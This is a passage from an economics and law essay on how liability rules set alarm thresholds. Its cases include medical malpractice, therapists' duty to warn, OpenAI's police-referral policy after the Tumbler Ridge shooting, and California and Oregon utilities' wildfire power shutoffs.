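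Removing liability entirely thus had about the same effect as Kessler and McClellan found for reforms that only limited it. But military doctors may respond less to liability than private ones, because families sue the government instead of the doctor. Military doctors also see both patients who can sue and patients who can't, and may treat them alike out of habit, which would hide part of the effect.

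Childbirth was again different. In a 2020 companion article, Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity increases C-sections and the intensity of treatment during birth, without a measurable effect on health. This matches Currie and MacLeod's finding, which relied on a different source of legal variation.

### Mammograms

A radiologist's decision to call a woman back for more images after a screening mammogram is much like sounding an alarm. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, but an unnecessary recall seldom does, even though it causes anxiety, further scans and sometimes a biopsy.

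Joann Elmore and colleagues asked in 2005 whether fear of lawsuits affects the recall rate. They surveyed radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire and matched the answers of 124 with their records. About three in four were concerned about malpractice in mammography, and 59% said that this concern moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. They estimated their own risk of a lawsuit at well above the historical rate. But neither their concern nor their experience of being sued was significantly associated with their recall or false alarm rates.

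The null result does not rule out an effect, because if nearly every radiologist fears being sued, all of them may recall too many women, and comparing the more fearful with the less fearful would miss it. In 2003, Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues reported that recall rates were about twice as high in the United States as in the United Kingdom, although the two countries found cancer at similar rates. Fear of malpractice suits is one possible reason, but British programs also differ in their recall targets, in how many mammograms each radiologist reads and in how often a second radiologist checks them.

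Evidence on imaging in general suggests that liability has some effect. Katherine Baicker, Elliott Fisher and Amitabh Chandra reported in 2007 that a 10% increase in a state's average malpractice payments per doctor was associated with a 2.2% increase in Medicare spending on imaging. Emily Carrier and colleagues found in 2010 that doctors worried about lawsuits even in states where the risk was low. If operators respond to the liability they imagine, a reform that lowers b on paper may not change the threshold.

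### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Poddar killed her two months later, and her parents sued.

The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that if a therapist determines, or should have determined under the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. The court accepted that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and that needless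 warnings would breach patients' confidence, but it gave more weight to the victim's safety.

The ruling made therapists liable for failing to warn of a threat, without setting a threshold for how probable the violence had to be. California's legislature narrowed this liability in 1985. Therapists are now liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a safe harbor protects them if they make reasonable efforts to inform both the victim and the police. Some other states also require a warning, while others only permit one.

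*Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compares homicide rates across states as their laws changed and estimates that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. Edwards's explanation is that patients who expect a therapist to report them hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists have a reason to avoid dangerous patients. The models in earlier sections assume that moving the threshold doesn't change the forecast. If he is right, lowering the threshold makes the forecast less accurate, because it depends on what people are willing to disclose.

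The estimated 5% increase in homicides seems too large. If people who are in therapy, or would be without the law, commit one homicide in ten, their homicides would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Many states also adopted their rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was raising homicide rates much more in some places than in others. State homicide figures cannot show whether anyone left therapy or stopped talking about violence.

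Therapists may also have changed their behavior before their own state's law took effect. Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed therapists around the country in the years after *Tarasoff* and found that many outside California already believed the ruling applied to them. A later law in their own state may therefore have changed little. Edwards's mechanism remains plausible, but the 5% figure is weak evidence for it.

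### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

Like a therapist, OpenAI has to decide whether to warn others about someone who may be dangerous, but it has hundreds of millions of users. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

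O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether to ban the user and whether to refer her to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. She later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

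The dispute is therefore more about the threshold than the detector. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by a plaintiffs' law firm, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

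OpenAI's public wording has changed. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported that in August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter said the criteria had become more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, says that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Replacing "may" with a commitment and dropping "serious physical" suggests a lower threshold, but neither version gives a probability.

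The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge cannot have started this change, because O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that the work with outside experts on the criteria had begun "several months" earlier. After the shooting, OpenAI added a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Public anger, pressure from ministers and the prospect of lawsuits came at the same time, and rival companies saw the same events, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

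The first suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting came in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The victims and families allege that OpenAI was negligent not to report the shooter's chats. To win, they will probably have to persuade a court that a chatbot company owes strangers a duty like a therapist's, and that the police would have prevented the attack. Even California's law for therapists requires a reasonably identifiable victim, so OpenAI's current policy may cover threats that a therapist could lawfully keep confidential.

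OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts can hear them. In motions quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Canadian law would probably also leave OpenAI with a smaller b, because Canada's Supreme Court has limited damages for pain and suffering since 1978 and British Columbia does not compensate families for grief. A California judge could apply Canadian law even if the cases stay in California.

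OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet. The referral may have saved the child's life, but the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

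An invented example shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose an attack causes $80 million of harm and a referral would prevent one attack in ten, so L averages $8 million. If a referral costs $20,000 in police time and harm to the user, the cost-loss threshold is 0.25%. Of every 400 people referred at that probability, on average 399 would not have attacked anyone. OpenAI would bear little of the cost of those false alarms, apart from losing some users. Referring so many people could also lead users to hide their intentions, as Edwards suggests patients do, or to switch to a service that doesn't monitor them.

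More referrals also require more reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Measures that burden users less can have lower thresholds. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing how many of its referrals turn out to be false alarms.

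## Power shutoffs in California under strict liability

According to the models, a utility would cut the power too often if it paid for fire damage while its customers bore the losses from outages. California comes close to meeting these conditions. Most of the state buys electricity from three investor-owned utilities: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in the north and center, Southern California Edison (Edison) around Los Angeles, and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E). Power lines caused less than 1% of California's ignitions but most of its fire damage between 2008 and 2019, according to Malloy's *Essays in Public Economics* (2023). Fires started by power lines are often severe because the winds that blow branches into wires also spread the flames.

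### Who pays for a fire

California's constitution entitles owners to compensation when a government damages their private property for a public purpose, and an owner who sues for it brings a claim of inverse condemnation. California courts apply the same doctrine to investor-owned utilities, so a homeowner who sues over a wildfire has to prove that the utility's equipment caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Gradwohl (2020) traces the rule to the idea that it is fairer to spread the costs of infrastructure across the public, which can absorb them more easily than the few people whose property is damaged. Victims can also sue for negligence, as they can elsewhere, but Legal Planet's *Wildfire Liability in California* (2025) explains that the state's doctrine makes utilities especially attractive to sue. PG&E faced 750 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and eventually agreed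 to a $13.5 billion settlement.

Spreading the cost works only if the utility can raise its prices, much as a government raises taxes. A California court relied on that comparison in *Barham v. Southern California Edison* (1999), and for the next 18 years utilities expected to recover any uninsured fire costs from their customers. SDG&E was the first to test this, after its lines started several destructive fires in 2007 and the damages exceeded its insurance. In late 2017 the California Public Utilities Commission (the Commission), which sets electricity prices, refused to let SDG&E charge customers for the difference because the company had not done enough to prevent the fires. Since then, Malloy explains, a utility has been able to pass on these costs only if the Commission finds that it acted prudently. A 2018 law lists 12 criteria for that decision, covering the design, maintenance and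 operation of the lines and the severity of the weather.

California therefore applies two liability rules to the same fire. The utility is strictly liable to the people whose property burned. Its shareholders bear the loss only if the Commission faults the company, which puts them in roughly the position of a defendant under an uncertain negligence standard. In the private threshold, (a/b)(C/L), the shareholders' b was close to zero for uninsured losses before 2017. It is now closer to the chance that the Commission will find the utility imprudent. The utility also has to pay the victims long before it learns whether the Commission will fault it, a wait that lasted ten years for SDG&E.

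### Who pays for a shutoff

Customers who lose power in a shutoff have little chance of compensation. In 2019 Anthony Gantner filed a $2.5 billion class action against PG&E on behalf of people who had lost power that fall, some of them for days. They had also lost food, phone service, running water and business. Gantner argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. He did not claim that the shutoffs themselves broke any rules.

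In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit seeking damages over power shutoffs. Section 1759 of the state's Public Utilities Code bars lawsuits that would interfere with the work of the Public Utilities Commission, which had told utilities to shut off power only when the safety benefits outweigh the harm. The court thought that damages would increase "the risk that potential tort liability will factor into a utility's shutoff decision-making".

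That reasoning is sound if utilities otherwise weigh the two harms neutrally. But liability for fires already gives them a reason to favor shutoffs, and the suit would have added a cost to shutting off power. If PG&E had to pay for every outage, its a would rise toward 1. In the simple model, this would correct the threshold of a utility that bears the full cost of its fires but make it too high for one that can pass most fire costs on to customers.

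Under the California Supreme Court's ruling, customers may still be able to sue a utility that was negligent and violated the Commission's rules when it ordered or carried out a shutoff. The court did not decide whether a narrower suit over poor maintenance could succeed, or whether PG&E could rely on its own Rule 14, under which it owes nothing for a shutoff that is, in its "sole opinion", necessary for public safety. Customers can complain to the Commission, which can fine a utility but cannot award them damages.

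The ruling also affects maintenance. The Commission judges a shutoff by the conditions on the day, including the state of the lines, and not by how they got that way. A neglected line is more likely to start a fire in the same wind, so it reaches the shutoff threshold in weaker wind, and customers bear most of the cost of the extra shutoffs. Liability for fires still gives the utility a reason to trim trees and replace old equipment. But a shutoff removes the same liability for less money, and Malloy's economic model predicts that utilities will use more shutoffs and invest less in their lines when those investments earn less.

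### The regulator's conditions

Lawsuits over the 2007 Witch Fire, one of the SDG&E fires, played a large part in the development of shutoffs, according to *Wildfires and Powerline Ignitions* (Gershunov 2025). Soon after the fires, SDG&E asked the Commission to approve a shutoff program. The Commission refused in 2009, although it accepted that utilities may cut power in an emergency. It told SDG&E that any new proposal must weigh the reduction in fire risk against the burden on customers. The Commission issued guidelines for SDG&E in 2012 and extended them to the other utilities in 2018.

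Under these guidelines a shutoff is a "last resort". The utility must reasonably believe that strong winds pose an imminent and significant risk of toppling its lines or causing serious problems with vegetation. It must also consider alternatives, warn customers and report to the Commission afterward. The Commission has declined to make any wind speed decisive, and it lets the utility decide when to shut off power because only the utility knows its equipment well enough. An operator therefore has no numerical due threshold to aim for.

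The Commission's largest penalty was a $106 million fine against PG&E over the shutoffs of fall 2019, mostly for poor notice rather than for the threshold it used. PG&E had failed to warn about 50,000 customers, including some 1,100 enrolled in a program for people with medical needs, and its website and outage maps had not worked properly. A separate investigation found that PG&E had not identified the dangers of a shutoff or weighed them against the benefits, a comparison central to the cost-loss rule. For that violation, the Commission adjusted the company's rates instead of fining it, partly because it did not want to discourage necessary shutoffs.

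If the $2.5 billion that Gantner demanded was close to the true cost of the 2019 shutoffs, the fine was about 4% of that cost. Its effect on the threshold was even smaller, because PG&E could avoid most of a similar fine by sending better warnings while shutting off just as many lines.

### How PG&E decides

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2025) describes a small shutoff on 20 January 2025, when the company cut power to 583 customers in Kern County, north of Los Angeles, for most of a day. It had started preparing three days earlier, when its meteorologists saw dry Santa Ana winds in the forecast.

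PG&E first checks for a minimum level of wind and dryness, to rule out shutoffs on days when a fire would probably not spread. Malloy gives the minimum conditions from PG&E's 2021 plan: sustained wind above 20 mph, relative humidity below 30%, moisture in dead vegetation below 9%, and a score above 0.2 on the company's Fire Potential Index, which estimates the probability that a fire would become catastrophic if one started. *Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports* (Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania) collects similar figures from reports for 2021 to 2024 and compares them with SDG&E's. The table lists these older cutoffs beside the forecasts for the two local circuits (groups of neighborhood lines) that PG&E shut off in January 2025.

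| Forecast | PG&E cutoff | SDG&E cutoff | Tejon circuit | Lamont circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind | above 19 mph | above 25 mph | 31 mph | 25 mph |
| Relative humidity | below 30% | below 20% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Moisture in small dead fuel | below 9% | below 7% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| Moisture in larger dead fuel | below 12% | below 10% | 8.9% | 10.4% |

SDG&E requires stronger wind and drier air than PG&E before a shutoff. Conditions on the Lamont circuit would have easily met SDG&E's humidity threshold but neither of its moisture thresholds, and the forecast wind was exactly at the cutoff, not above it. These requirements do not make SDG&E less cautious overall, because they are only the first step in deciding on a shutoff, and its lines and vegetation differ from PG&E's.

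If the minimum conditions hold, PG&E estimates the probability that its equipment will start a catastrophic fire. One machine-learning model, trained on ten years of weather and about 500,000 outages, predicts the chance that the weather will damage a line or blow something into it. A second model predicts the chance that such an outage will start a fire. PG&E multiplies the resulting ignition probability by the Fire Potential Index. For the Tejon circuit, the index was 22.5% and the product was 0.68%, which implies an ignition probability of about 3%.

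PG&E's cutoff for local lines is a 0.7% probability of a catastrophic fire, or 7 on the company's scale, which multiplies the probability by 1,000. If the probabilities are calibrated, this threshold is optimal when a catastrophic fire would cost about 143 times as much as a shutoff. PG&E chose it by simulation, however, and did not derive it from costs. The company ran 68 versions of its rules through past weather data, which produced more than 2,500 simulated shutoffs, and looked for a version that would have cut power before the worst fires without affecting too many customers. PG&E reports that at 0.7%, the rules would have called for shutoffs before the Camp, Tubbs, Nuns, Atlas, Kincade and Zogg fires, some of the most destructive in the state's history.

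This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because PG&E chose the rules using the same six fires, and the next fire may start in some other way. The method also makes it hard to tell how much weight PG&E gives an outage. The company implicitly set that weight when it decided how many hypothetical shutoffs were too many, but it did not state it.

Neither circuit reached the cutoff. Tejon fell just short, and Lamont's probability was 0.07%, a tenth of the required level. But PG&E can also shut off a line if a fire would be unusually destructive, even if one is unlikely to start. To judge this, it relies on Technosylva, a company that simulates more than 100 million fires a day to predict how fast they would spread and how intensely they would burn. This approach follows the cost-loss rule, since a larger L justifies a lower threshold. It also allows for causes that PG&E's models predict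 poorly, such as animals touching the wires.

PG&E may also cut power to lines with known problems, such as a damaged tree nearby or equipment awaiting repair. Both circuits had such problems, which probably helps explain the decision on Lamont. PG&E says its experts sometimes include areas in a shutoff that do not strictly meet its criteria. The shutoff came less than two weeks after the Eaton fire devastated a suburb of Los Angeles, so the experts may also have been more cautious than usual.

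### The ratio of wildfire risk to shutoff harm

Before shutting off a line, PG&E compares the harm from a fire with the harm from the outage, scoring both on one scale that combines deaths, lost service and money. For a fire, it uses the simulated number of people and buildings affected. For an outage, it multiplies the number of customers by the expected duration, gives extra weight to customers with medical needs, and estimates deaths based on earlier blackouts, such as the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. It then divides the fire score by the outage score, and a ratio above one supports a shutoff.

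On paper, this calculation counts a burned house the same whether PG&E, its customers or an insurer bears the loss, and it counts outages even though customers cannot sue over them. In the private threshold, this means a and b are both 1, as they should be. Liability can still influence the result through the values PG&E assigns to each harm and through the people who make the final decision.

The ratio was about 67 for the Tejon circuit and 21 for Lamont. For the four high-voltage transmission lines that PG&E also shut off, it ranged from 8.5 to about 250. Ratios this high would seem to clearly justify the shutoff if they took into account how unlikely a fire was, but it is unclear whether they do. Khan and colleagues describe the scores as weighted by probability, but PG&E's own list of inputs includes the simulated damage, the customers and the length of the outage, and no ignition probability.

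If the ratio leaves out the probability of a fire (p), it only tests whether a fire would be worse than an outage (L > C), and almost any line near dry brush and houses would pass. The cost-loss rule requires pL > C, so the ratio would have to exceed 1/p. Multiplying each ratio by PG&E's fire probability gives about 0.46 for Tejon and 0.015 for Lamont, both below one. A ratio of 21 therefore does not by itself justify a shutoff, but these products are too rough to prove that the shutoff was a mistake. PG&E's probability is the highest value for a single place and hour, so the chance of a fire somewhere on the circuit during the whole outage was greater. The scores also give extra weight to very large disasters.

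A ratio below one does not rule out a shutoff. The simulations cover only the first eight hours of a fire, which PG&E says can greatly understate the damage. The meteorologist in charge may therefore still recommend cutting the power, and a company officer makes the final decision. This discretion is reasonable when a model has a known flaw, but it biases decisions toward shutoffs if nobody also corrects for errors that favor them.

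After the wind dropped, crews inspected 51 miles of line and found no damage and nothing that might have caused a spark. The strongest gust had reached 45 mph. The shutoff was therefore probably a false alarm, as nearly all shutoffs at such low probabilities will be. These inspections provide some evidence about what would have happened with the power on. If crews kept finding less damage than the models predicted, that would suggest the forecasts were too high.

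PG&E received 13 complaints and one damage claim within about a week. It had used switches to isolate the dangerous sections, which kept the power on for 478 other customers.

### What the shutoff records show

In *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, Vilgalys (2023) compiled the utilities' reports to the Commission. The table counts a customer once for each shutoff, so a household that lost power three times is counted three times.

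| Year | PG&E | Edison | SDG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 179 |
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 884 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 17,111 |
| 2018 | 47,324 | 0 | 21,036 |
| 2019 | 1,987,783 | 196,879 | 45,337 |
| 2020 | 645,859 | 235,879 | 93,058 |
| 2021 | 79,630 | 117,690 | 0 |

PG&E's total fell by 96% in two years. Its average outage also shortened, from about 56 hours per customer in 2019 to 36 in 2021. Edison's total fell by much less, and its average outage grew from 30 hours to 53.

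Vilgalys also matched the shutoff records with census data on income, education, employment and health to see which customers lose power. PG&E and SDG&E shut off circuits in poorer areas more often than in richer ones, while Edison did the opposite. These differences remained after he accounted for population and weather. Poorer areas may have older equipment, and PG&E's lines did start more fires there, but he had no data on the condition of the lines.

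Edison also underestimated the harm from some shutoffs because it assumed that every customer would lose power for the same number of hours. Outages longer than a day tended to occur in poorer areas. Underestimating C makes the threshold too low, so Edison would have shut off circuits in those areas too readily even if it had wanted to treat everyone equally. It has since begun to give extra weight to vulnerable customers in parts of its calculation.

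Khan and colleagues tried to reconstruct how PG&E makes its shutoff decisions. Using circuits whose customers PG&E had warned of a possible shutoff, they trained a model to predict whether PG&E went ahead or canceled. The model was right 92.5% of the time, but PG&E went ahead in about 89% of the test cases, so always predicting a shutoff would have been nearly as accurate. The model identified only half of the cancellations.

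The paper's most useful result is that ordinary weather and vegetation forecasts explain PG&E's choices about as well as the company's more elaborate estimates do. Leaving out PG&E's own risk scores barely changed the accuracy, while leaving out vegetation moisture reduced it the most. The researchers also found 152 cases with an average ignition probability of only 0.2%, and PG&E shut off power in about a fifth of them. They call these decisions inconsistent and recommend an audit, but some of the inconsistency could come from facts missing from their data, such as a damaged pole. The sample also excludes every circuit that PG&E never considered shutting off, so the company's threshold for a shutoff cannot be estimated from it.

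### Did liability cause too many shutoffs?

Strict liability may lead a utility to overuse shutoffs because a shutoff costs the company little compared with liability for a fire. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated in an opinion article that PG&E lost $15 million to $20 million in revenue from its shutoff of 9 to 12 October 2019, and called such shutoffs "relatively cheap liability insurance". If the company counts only its own losses and not its customers', a $20 million shutoff would pay for itself by removing a 0.15% chance of another bill like the $13.5 billion settlement.

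Malloy provides the most direct evidence. He first compared shutoffs before and after the Commission's 2017 decision, which stopped utilities from automatically recovering fire costs from customers. Shutoffs occurred on 0.1% of days with a raised risk of ignition before the decision and on 4% after it.

We cannot tell how much of the rise in shutoffs after 2017 was due to liability, because much else changed at about the same time. The Commission approved PG&E's and Edison's shutoff programs only in 2018, so the earlier period would have had few shutoffs under any liability rule. The fires of 2017 and 2018 killed many people and showed the utilities that their lines were more dangerous than they had thought. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, as Knuckey recounts in the trade publication RTO Insider, and a company cannot insure itself against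 a criminal conviction. Better forecasts also let utilities identify dangerous lines in advance.

SDG&E's history gives some support to the liability explanation. It was the only one of the three companies to use shutoffs before 2017, and the only one with fire damages that had exceeded its insurance. But it had asked for permission to use shutoffs by 2009, when it could still expect customers to cover the damages above its insurance. It may have doubted that they would, or it may simply have wanted to prevent another disaster.

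Malloy's second test avoids most of these problems because it compares days within 2018 to 2020, when the 2017 change was already in effect. The damages a utility would owe for a fire started by its line depend on whether the wind that day is blowing toward expensive neighborhoods or empty land. He found that a 10% increase in the value of the buildings downwind, about $680 million, raised the likelihood of a shutoff by 130% compared with the average.

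Utilities evidently respond to the amount of property at risk. This response may not be excessive, because a fire that would destroy more houses is also worse for everyone else. Under the cost-loss rule, a 10% increase in L lowers the best threshold by about 9%. That could more than double the number of shutoffs if many lines have forecasts just below the old threshold, or barely change it if few do. Utilities overuse shutoffs if their threshold is below C/L, and showing this requires an estimate of C.

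Malloy estimates the cost to customers and concludes that the 2017 change caused a net loss in the short run. The loss depends heavily on how he values electricity. It is $17 million at the ordinary retail price of 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, but $7 billion at $76 per kilowatt-hour, a high estimate of what a household would pay to avoid an outage. PG&E alone faced more than $30 billion in liability from the fires of 2017 and 2018, so preventing one more fire on that scale could outweigh even the higher figure. The conclusion that utilities overused shutoffs therefore depends on how many fires the shutoffs prevented, which nobody can observe.

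Malloy describes a 2020 study in which John Abatzoglou and colleagues applied PG&E's published weather criteria to the weather recorded in 2019. They found that the company had shut off power more often than those criteria implied, which suggests that PG&E was too cautious by its own standards. But PG&E had to decide from forecasts, and its weather model differed from the researchers'.

Liability alone does not easily explain the later decline in shutoffs. Inverse condemnation still applied in 2021, when PG&E's shutoffs were a small fraction of the 2019 total. By then the company had better models and more switches for isolating dangerous sections, and it was under pressure from the Commission. The weather also varies greatly from year to year. PG&E's largest shutoffs came while it was bankrupt, although the judgment-proof problem would suggest less caution from a company with so little left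 to lose. Its managers may have feared that another fire would destroy their plan to save the company.

Liability probably made the utilities more willing to shut off power, and in 2019 PG&E probably shut off too much. It had not estimated the harm that its shutoffs would cause. The evidence does not show how much of the excess came from liability and how much came from poor forecasts, a grid that PG&E could not divide into small sections, and the shock of the Camp Fire.

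### A faster switch

A shutoff based on a forecast must begin before anyone knows whether a line will fail. Since 2021, PG&E has also used "fast-trip" settings, which leave the power on but make the protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days. When a branch touches a wire, the equipment detects the abnormal current and cuts the power, often before the contact can start a fire.

Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, compared days with similar fire risk before and after PG&E introduced fast-trip settings. They estimate that on high-risk days the settings reduced fires caused by vegetation touching the lines by 82%, with a plausible range of 67% to 90%. Cutting back trees much further than the law requires reduced these fires by an estimated 48%, with a range of 3% to 73%. PG&E turned on the settings throughout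 its high-risk areas in 2022, so the researchers had no untreated lines to compare in the same years and had to predict from earlier data how many fires would have started without the change.

Fast-trip settings greatly weaken the case for a shutoff if they cut the chance of a fire by 82%. Suppose a line has a 2% chance of starting a fire and the best threshold for a shutoff is 1%. With the settings on, the chance falls to 0.36%, so the utility should leave the power on. A shutoff would be worthwhile only if the original chance exceeded about 5.6%. The settings may work less well in extreme winds, when a line can break and fall into dry grass. In January 2025 PG&E had turned on the settings in its high-risk areas and still decided that the Kern County lines were too dangerous to leave on.

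The settings also cause false alarms, because a branch can touch a line without starting a fire. The resulting outages come without warning, so they are harder to prepare for than planned shutoffs. Warner and colleagues included the cost of these outages, with separate values for homes, businesses and people who depend on medical devices. The total varied widely with those values but remained small compared with the cost of burying power lines, which was $4.3 million per mile in 2020.

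PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of line. The researchers estimate that fast-trip settings and occasional shutoffs could achieve the same reduction in risk with little or no burying, and save about $30 billion after counting the cost of the extra outages. However, burying a line eliminates almost all of its risk, while fast-trip settings leave about 18%.

PG&E has financial reasons to prefer burying lines to changing settings, which is cheaper. Regulators let utilities earn a return on the money they invest in equipment, so a buried line produces profit for decades, while a change of settings produces almost none. Liability strengthens this preference because the company may have to pay for the fires that the cheaper method fails to prevent. Warner and colleagues argue that liability and concern about public opinion both push utilities toward eliminating every ignition, whatever the cost to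 consumers. Strict liability can thus lead utilities to spend too much of their customers' money on wires, as well as to shut off their power too often.

### The wildfire fund and the Eaton fire

In July 2019, with PG&E in bankruptcy, California created a fund of about $21 billion to pay for future utility fires. Shareholders and customers each contribute about half. When a fire's damages exceed a set amount, the utility can draw on the fund to pay the victims. It must repay the money only if the Commission finds that it acted imprudently, and the law limits the repayment to a fraction of the utility's investment in its grid. A utility with a valid safety certificate is presumed to have acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt about its conduct.

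The fund combines several of the arrangements from the economic models. The contributions work like a flat insurance premium, because they do not depend on whether the utility leaves a dangerous line on. The limit on repayment is a damage cap, and the certificate is a safe harbor by presumption. All of them reduce b. Suppose a fire costs $20 billion, the utility would repay at most $4 billion, and it has a 50% chance of being found imprudent. Its expected share of the loss is then 10%. If it also bears 10% of the cost of a shutoff, its threshold is correct. If the chance of an imprudence finding is instead 10% and the utility still bears 10% of the shutoff cost, its share of the loss falls to 2% and its threshold is five times too high.

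These figures are invented, but they show why it is misleading to treat California's utilities simply as strictly liable. Since 2019, a utility with a good safety record may have had too little financial reason to shut off its lines. Fear of criminal charges, a damaged reputation or a finding of willful misconduct, which removes the cap, would give it more reason to do so.

The Eaton fire tested the arrangement when it began on 7 January 2025 near Edison's transmission lines in Eaton Canyon, above the suburb of Altadena. Khan and colleagues cite a count of more than 9,000 buildings destroyed and 18 people killed. Edison had shut off some neighborhood lines in the area but left the transmission lines on because the forecast wind was below the higher threshold it used for them. A higher threshold can be sensible because transmission towers are sturdier than neighborhood poles and shutting off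 a transmission line can affect far more people.

Edison said later in 2025 that the fire might have started at an old line, out of service for decades, if current in neighboring lines had briefly energized it. If that is right, the wind threshold was only part of the problem. A model that covers only active-line failures would underestimate the probability of a fire starting on an idle line. Lowering the threshold might have prevented this fire by luck, but it would also have caused shutoffs on many nights without that danger. Removing or properly grounding the old line would have caused customers no outages.

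The two largest Los Angeles fires of that month, Eaton and Palisades, caused an estimated $28 billion to $35 billion in insured losses, according to Knuckey. Only the Eaton fire has been linked to a utility's lines, but it was large enough to threaten the fund. In September 2025 California's legislature arranged for another $18 billion, again from shareholders and customers, and ordered a study of other ways to pay for such disasters.

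The Breakthrough Institute's *Rewiring Risk* argues that California should replace strict liability with a standard based on fault, as part of a package of four reforms. It contends that the present rule makes electricity customers insure against fires that utilities did not cause alone. Insurers that have paid homeowners can recover the money from the utility, so the losses end up on electricity bills. Insurance then costs too little in dangerous places, and people keep building there. Shavell's models also predict that full compensation has this effect.

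A fault standard might change shutoffs less than either side expects. The Commission already decides whether shareholders or customers pay based on whether the utility was prudent. If courts applied a similar test to victims' claims, a careless utility would still pay. The main difference is that homeowners and their insurers, instead of electricity customers, would bear the loss from fires the utility could not reasonably have prevented. The utility's shutoff threshold would change mainly because it would no longer have to pay victims billions first and then wait years for the Commission's decision.

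The effect would also depend on what courts counted as fault. If juries treated every destructive fire as proof that the utility should have shut off the line, the due threshold would be very low and shutoffs might even increase. A cap on damages would raise the threshold more reliably, but it would raise it most for the most destructive fires. Neither reform would make utilities pay more for needless outages. The Commission could do that by charging them for each hour a customer goes without power in a shutoff, which would raise a directly and give utilities a reason to use the fast-trip settings and smaller shutoffs wherever those are enough.

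## Negligence suits and approved safety plans outside California

In most American states, people whose homes burn in a power-line fire have to prove that the utility was careless, whereas California makes the utility pay even if it wasn't. The homeowners' lawyers often argue that the utility should have cut the power. A jury that agrees has in effect found the utility's shutoff threshold too high, even if neither side gave a number. The largest of these lawsuits concerns PacifiCorp, a Berkshire Hathaway company that operates in Oregon as Pacific Power.

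### PacifiCorp in the 2020 windstorm

Strong east winds drove fires across Oregon over the Labor Day weekend of September 2020. The fires killed 11 people and destroyed more than 3,000 buildings, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). PacifiCorp kept its power lines live despite warnings of extreme fire danger. The plaintiffs said one warning came from the governor's chief of staff, according to Insurance Journal's *PacifiCorp Could Owe Billions After Jury Verdict in Devastating Oregon Wildfires* (2023). Portland General Electric, the state's largest utility, cut power to about 5,000 customers near Mount Hood that weekend.

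PacifiCorp had concentrated its fire precautions on the 17% of its territory that it considered most dangerous, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that its plan for the weekend covered only those zones. In their account of decisions elsewhere, reported in *Jury begins deliberations in 2020 Labor Day wildfire lawsuit against PacifiCorp* (Haas, 2023), executives said that company policy left shutoffs to front-line workers, and a systems operator testified that no supervisor had worked the night shift when the major fires broke out. The lines stayed on even as workers took calls about damaged equipment.

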